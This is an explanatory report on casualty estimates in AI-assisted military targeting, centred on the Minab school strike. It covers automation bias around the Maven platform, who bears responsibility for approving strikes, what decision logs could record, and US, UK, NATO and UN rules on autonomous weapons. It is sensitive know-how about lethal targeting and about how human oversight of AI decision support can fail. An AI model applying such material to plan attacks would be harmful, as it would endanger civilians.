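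In September 2026, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the causes included old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian protection staff and too much reliance on AI. The staff responsible for protecting civilians never reviewed the site. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

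The two accounts are compatible. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nobody has shown that AI chose the school. The original mistake was an outdated entry in a database that people maintained. But the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* reports that some staff apparently expected the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, to warn them about old or contradictory data. This would be a form of automation bias in which people treat the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody has checked.

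Palantir, which makes the platform, says that it is not responsible for the data users enter and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies.

The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike by mid-October 2026, although a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible. UN investigators said in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold the full report until after the US midterm elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

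No published account gives the casualty estimate the commanders saw, if they saw one. But because the school was listed as an IRGC building, the standard calculation would have counted anyone inside as a fighter and estimated zero civilian casualties for the building.

The school was less than 100 yards from the naval base. If the database had listed it as a school, planners would have had to protect it and consider its pupils when attacking the base. One wrong entry could therefore remove more than 100 children from the estimates for both the school and the base.

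A note such as "site last checked in 2019" would have been more useful than a casualty figure. So would a probability of misidentification, if the force had known how often old entries in its database were wrong. Suppose 2% were wrong, and a misidentified building held an average of 150 civilians. Each strike based on an old entry would then add three expected civilian deaths that the standard estimate leaves out, and 1,000 such strikes would be expected to hit 20 wrong buildings. The commander wouldn't know which 20, but would have a strong reason to have someone look for them before the attack.

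### Strikes that did not happen

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from attacks that went ahead. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) contains one of the clearest records of an estimate that may have stopped an attack. In December 1998, senior US officials considered firing cruise missiles at a house in Kandahar, Afghanistan, where they had heard that Osama bin Laden would spend the night. General Anthony Zinni predicted that the strike would kill or wound well over 200 people and worried that it would damage a nearby mosque. A senior intelligence officer on the Joint Staff expected about half as many casualties and no damage to the mosque.

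The officials decided not to recommend the strike. One of them, Richard Clarke, wrote a few weeks later that they had considered the intelligence only half reliable and had worried about killing or injuring perhaps 300 people. The casualty estimate therefore probably contributed to the decision, but nobody can say whether it alone would have stopped them from recommending the strike if they had been sure that bin Laden was there. It is also impossible to say which estimate was closest, because no missiles were launched.

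Leaders who expect civilian casualties can also change the method of attack. In February 2022 President Joe Biden sent special forces to capture or kill the Islamic State leader Abu Ibrahim al-Qurayshi at a house in northern Syria. Biden said he had chosen a raid over an air strike to reduce civilian casualties, despite the greater danger to US troops. Families lived in the house, and US officials said some got out safely. Rescue workers still counted 13 dead, including six children. US officials said that al-Qurayshi had blown himself up along with members of his family.

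Both cases are public for unusual reasons. A commission investigated the first after bin Laden's organisation had killed almost 3,000 people, and a president announced the second as a success. When an ordinary commander sees an estimate of 12 civilian casualties and tells the staff to find another way, there is no inquiry or announcement, so the public is unlikely to learn of it.

Much of the restraint probably happens even earlier, before anyone has made a formal decision. The Intercept (2023) interviewed an analyst from a US strike cell, a team that watched drone video and helped decide on attacks in Somalia. He said a target had to meet a series of conditions, which the team called "wickets", including the absence of civilians. If a child walked into view and the team waited, the drone might follow the suspect for another hour, and the team might log the wait without the reason. Or the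 suspect might drive away and the team might turn to somebody else.

Attacks that were changed to reduce casualties are just as hard to find. If a planner replaces a 500-pound bomb with a smaller one and nine people next door survive, the final file may list only the smaller bomb and an estimate of three civilian casualties. To an outsider, it looks like a routine strike. The nine people will never know they were in danger, and neither Airwars nor a journalist has any reason to visit the street.

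Failures to prevent civilian deaths leave much more evidence than cancelled attacks do, including bodies, damaged buildings, relatives who talk to reporters and sometimes an official inquiry. A collection of cases based on this evidence will make estimates look less useful than they are. Armed forces can create the opposite impression by releasing videos of attacks they called off while keeping their failures secret. Suppose that commanders considered 1,000 attacks, cancelled 200 because of the estimates and carried out the other 800, killing 400 civilians. Somebody who counted only the dead would not know that the estimates had stopped 200 attacks.

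## Does seeing the figure make the decider responsible, and do any rules require it?

Suppose a commander reads "12 expected civilian casualties", approves the night strike on the headquarters, and the bomb kills or injures 60 people. A log of the screen would seem to establish that the commander is responsible, because the commander knew that the strike would probably harm civilians, could have refused it and is on record as approving it. Without the display, the commander could claim that nobody had warned of civilians nearby. Showing the figure might therefore be worthwhile for accountability, even if it never changed a decision.

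Knowledge also matters in law. Under Article 85 of Protocol I, wilfully launching an indiscriminate attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause excessive civilian harm is a grave breach, which states must prosecute, if it kills or seriously injures people. A saved screen showing 250 expected civilian casualties would be good evidence of that knowledge. If the screen showed 12 and the strike harmed 60, the record could instead help the commander by supporting the defence that there was no reason to expect so many.

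### What did the commander know, and could the commander refuse?

In *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm by teams of people and AI, Devitt (2022) sets out when a person deserves blame. The person's action must have been a significant cause of the harm and must have been faulty. Someone who foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it is reckless, and someone who never considers the probable harm is negligent. The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. People who were misinformed are not to blame unless they kept themselves from being properly informed.

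By this test, a commander who saw the figure of 12 may still not have understood the situation. Suppose the estimate came from images taken 80 days earlier, before families moved into the basement. If the screen showed the age of the images and the commander ignored it, the commander was at least negligent. If the screen did not show the age, blame depends on whether a reasonable commander would have asked. A commander who told the staff to stop sending such details would be to blame for not knowing them.

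The situation can also change after the approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible if their attacks break the law. An estimate of zero civilian casualties for tanks in an open field would be of little use for judging the danger once they were parked between houses.

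The power to refuse a strike depends partly on having time to review it. An officer who spends about 20 seconds on each target, as one reportedly did in Gaza, has the authority to refuse but little chance of finding a reason to. Commanders often can't give themselves more time. If a force wants a commander to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 strikes a day, it needs about 167 hours of commanders' time daily, or 21 commanders working eight-hour shifts. The senior leaders who set the number of strikes and staff therefore determine how carefully commanders can review each strike.

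Pressure to approve can be less visible. If approval takes one click while refusal requires a written explanation and a call from headquarters, a tired commander has a reason to approve. Devitt warns that layers of information and automated assessments can "nudge or coerce" people into compliance. Witnesses similarly warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions involving AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

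Requiring commanders to accept responsibility explicitly, as Arkin's procedure for overriding a prohibition does, would at least make clear to them that the decision is theirs, but it would not give them more time or better information.

The argument that seeing the figure makes the commander responsible is strongest when the figure is roughly right, its weaknesses are visible and refusing is a normal part of the job. If the commander saw an accurate estimate of 60 civilian casualties, knew that a smaller bomb would do the same job with far fewer and chose the larger bomb anyway, the record would be strong evidence against the commander. The argument is weakest when the figure is wrong in a way the commander couldn't detect, and people often want to investigate those strikes.

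### Could the commander become a scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

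A casualty display could strengthen that protection. Without one, investigators of the headquarters strike might have asked why nobody had counted the families in the basement. With a log showing that the commander approved a figure of 12 at 22:04, they could stop at the commander, who would be easy to name, even though the cause might lie with a dozen people who maintained a population table over several years.

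Devitt expects society to punish operators after such incidents, while those who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability. The political scientist Neta Crawford argues that armed forces tend to blame disproportionate civilian harm on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. To these Devitt adds "cooked" apples, good people whom the military has put in an impossible position. They may become detached from their work or suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

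The display might make a commander look more responsible but feel less responsible. In one of the experiments described earlier, cadets reported feeling less responsible when an AI advised them. The AI gave them recommendations rather than casualty figures, so a figure alone may not have this effect.

Devitt's argument is mainly conceptual, and nobody knows how many commanders have taken the blame for a faulty estimate. It could be just as common for no one to take the blame. International criminal law focuses on intentional acts by individuals, which Devitt thinks makes conviction very difficult. Officials can then excuse the commander because the estimate was wrong, and the people who produced it because the commander made the decision.

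The idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't itself imply either outcome. Responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide. If an analyst knowingly supplied old data and the commander ignored a warning about its age, both are to blame, and the analyst's fault doesn't halve the commander's.

### Who is responsible for the figure?

Crawford separates civilian harm into genuine accidents, systemic harm and harm that leaders foresee and accept as a military necessity. If the bomb's guidance fails without warning and the bomb hits the clinic, the harm may be a genuine accident. If the planners predict 12 casualties and 12 occur, somebody accepted them. The 60 casualties could be systemic harm, because the same population table would produce the same error beside every building where displaced families were sheltering. Crawford thinks armed forces too often treat systemic harm as accidental,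 although they could reduce it by changing their rules and procedures.

The people who choose what a system measures can cause systemic harm without ever seeing a target. Devitt gives the example of software engineers who spend most of their time teaching a system to recognise military targets and little on protected objects. The system may then find a headquarters easily but miss a clinic. A manager who knows about the gap and still releases the software is reckless by Devitt's definition, and one who never asks how well it recognises clinics is negligent.

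People who supply data can fairly be held responsible for an error if they could have foreseen it and had the means to correct it. It would make little sense to blame the US analysts who recorded the changes at the Minab school in a separate system if they could not update the main targeting database. The officials who knew that the two systems were separate, and had the money and authority to connect them, would bear more responsibility.

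Those who set limits make part of the decision in advance. In the earlier example of 100 strikes that each fell within the limit of five, no single commander approves anything close to the total of 240 expected deaths. A senior leader who sets the limit and receives the weekly totals knows that the policy will probably kill about 240 civilians, and so understands the overall toll better than the people who review each strike, even if that leader never looks at the screen for any of them.

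Crawford would go further and treat the military organisation itself as morally responsible. Critics object that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame, but it can pay compensation, replace a table and change its rules, which may matter more to the survivors. Article 91 of Protocol I already makes a party to a conflict legally responsible for everything its armed forces do, so a state may owe compensation even if no commander deserves punishment.

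### What would a useful record contain?

A log that records only "commander approved, 12 expected casualties" helps investigators blame the commander but has little other use. The table shows a fuller record for the headquarters, with invented details.

| Entry | Example | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The screen as the commander saw it | "12 casualties", with no mention of the basement | What the commander had a chance to know |
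| Inputs and their age | Population table from last year, images 80 days old | Whether the data caused the error |
| Earlier versions of the estimate | 31 at 20:10, then 29 at 20:25 after a change to the affected floor space | Whether staff adjusted the figure to get below a limit |
| Alternatives offered | A smaller bomb with 3 expected casualties | Whether a less harmful attack was available |
| Time spent | File opened at 22:04:10, approved at 22:04:31 | Whether anyone could have read it properly |
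| Reasons given | "Officers expected to leave by morning" | Why the commander did not wait |
| Later outcome | 60 casualties, according to hospital records and interviews | How wrong the estimate was |

Earlier versions of the estimate are easy to forget, but they could be the most revealing entry in the record. In a single file, a fall from 31 to 29 might reflect a careful correction. But if a comparison across files shows dozens of estimates in one office falling from just above the limit of 30 to just below it, and very few moving the other way, staff are probably adjusting estimates to get under the limit.

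The time logged for a decision can misrepresent how long a commander considered it. A commander who approved after 21 seconds may have discussed the target for an hour beforehand, and one who had the file open for much longer may have been away from it. Written reasons can also become formulaic. If 400 approvals contain the same sentence about military necessity, a reviewer learns almost nothing from it about any of them. Forces should require a written reason for both approvals and refusals, so that neither takes less effort.

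Logs can't show whether a commander felt free to refuse a strike. Devitt suggests adding questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, an interview technique for reconstructing how a person made a decision. Investigators could ask what would have happened if the commander had said no, or who else the commander thought was checking the data. Devitt also adapts a workplace health and safety framework to identify psychological risks before a system causes harm. For example, a unit might find that its officers routinely approve strikes at the end of 14-hour shifts.

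After the strike, the record could help investigators find the faulty input and any other approved attacks that depend on it. If the population table was wrong about this basement, staff should stop the next strike that uses the same table for the same neighbourhood. Stopping that strike is more urgent than deciding whom to punish, because it can still save people. The record could also support a prosecution or a compensation claim, and add a case to the comparison of predicted and actual casualties.

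Using officers' written reasons to learn from mistakes can conflict with using them to prosecute. Officers who expect a prosecutor to read their reasons may write as little as possible, or ask a lawyer to write them. Air accident investigators deal with a similar problem by separating the search for causes from assigning blame. A force could do the same for honest mistakes, as long as it did not protect deliberate killing or falsified estimates.

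Secrecy limits all of this, because a record may reveal things an enemy could exploit, such as an informant, the quality of a satellite or the number of casualties a force is willing to accept. Relatives of the dead are therefore unlikely to see the records, and the people who can see them usually belong to the organisation under investigation. An outside inspector with a security clearance could compare the estimates with the actual death tolls and publish the totals. The force could also publish a digital fingerprint of each record on the day of the strike, which would let the inspector check later that nobody had altered the record, without revealing its contents.

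### Do any rules require the figure?

No public rule seems to require every commander to see a figure for expected civilian harm. The laws of war require deciders to consider the harm, and a verbal warning from an adviser could in principle satisfy that duty. The 2015 US estimation method comes closer because it requires a number for strikes that reach level 5, but many strikes pass at an earlier level.

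The ICRC holds that people, not software, must make legal judgements such as whether harm would be excessive, and that they cannot transfer responsibility for them to a machine. It also says that relying on a single system's output for such a judgement is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all available information. It therefore wants users to be able to understand and challenge what a system produces. This position would let a commander question the figure of 12, but it does not require anyone to calculate it.

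**US policy.** The main US text on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designs that let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. According to Just Security, this phrase has no agreed definition, and US diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The directive covers weapons, but casualty estimates usually come from planning software. A commander could use such software to plan the headquarters strike and then drop an ordinary bomb with no autonomy.

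In a June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, but no revised text seems to have become public by early December. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists accountability as one of the memorandum's four pillars, but that pillar concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, and does not mention civilian casualties in attacks.

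The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new edition says more about reducing civilian harm and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. The new edition also anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and suggests that future wars may require complete autonomy. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, so the public can't check whether it addresses displaying casualty estimates.

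In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons and military AI to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A record of target selection could explain why the software picked the headquarters but still omit the 12 people next door. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

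The committee approved the draft, but that did not make it law. Much of its language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Reed is in line to chair the committee after his party takes control of the Senate in January 2027, so he may be able to revive the idea if this version fails.

**British and NATO policy.** The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for clear human responsibility, for the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs, and for an assessment of how a system affects people throughout its life. The last of these comes closest to covering civilian harm, but the ministry could probably satisfy it with a general study before buying the system. NATO's principles, which the allies adopted in 2021, also include human responsibility, explainability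 and traceability. A screen could satisfy the explainability principle by showing why the software recognised the headquarters, without showing the neighbours.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch called on states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol based on that work.

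The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate one; 163 states had supported such a mandate in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

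Even a binding treaty might not apply to the headquarters display, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. In the headquarters strike, a commander knows the target and approves the attack. To guarantee that commander a casualty estimate, states would have to extend the talks to decision-support software or write the requirement into their own targeting rules.
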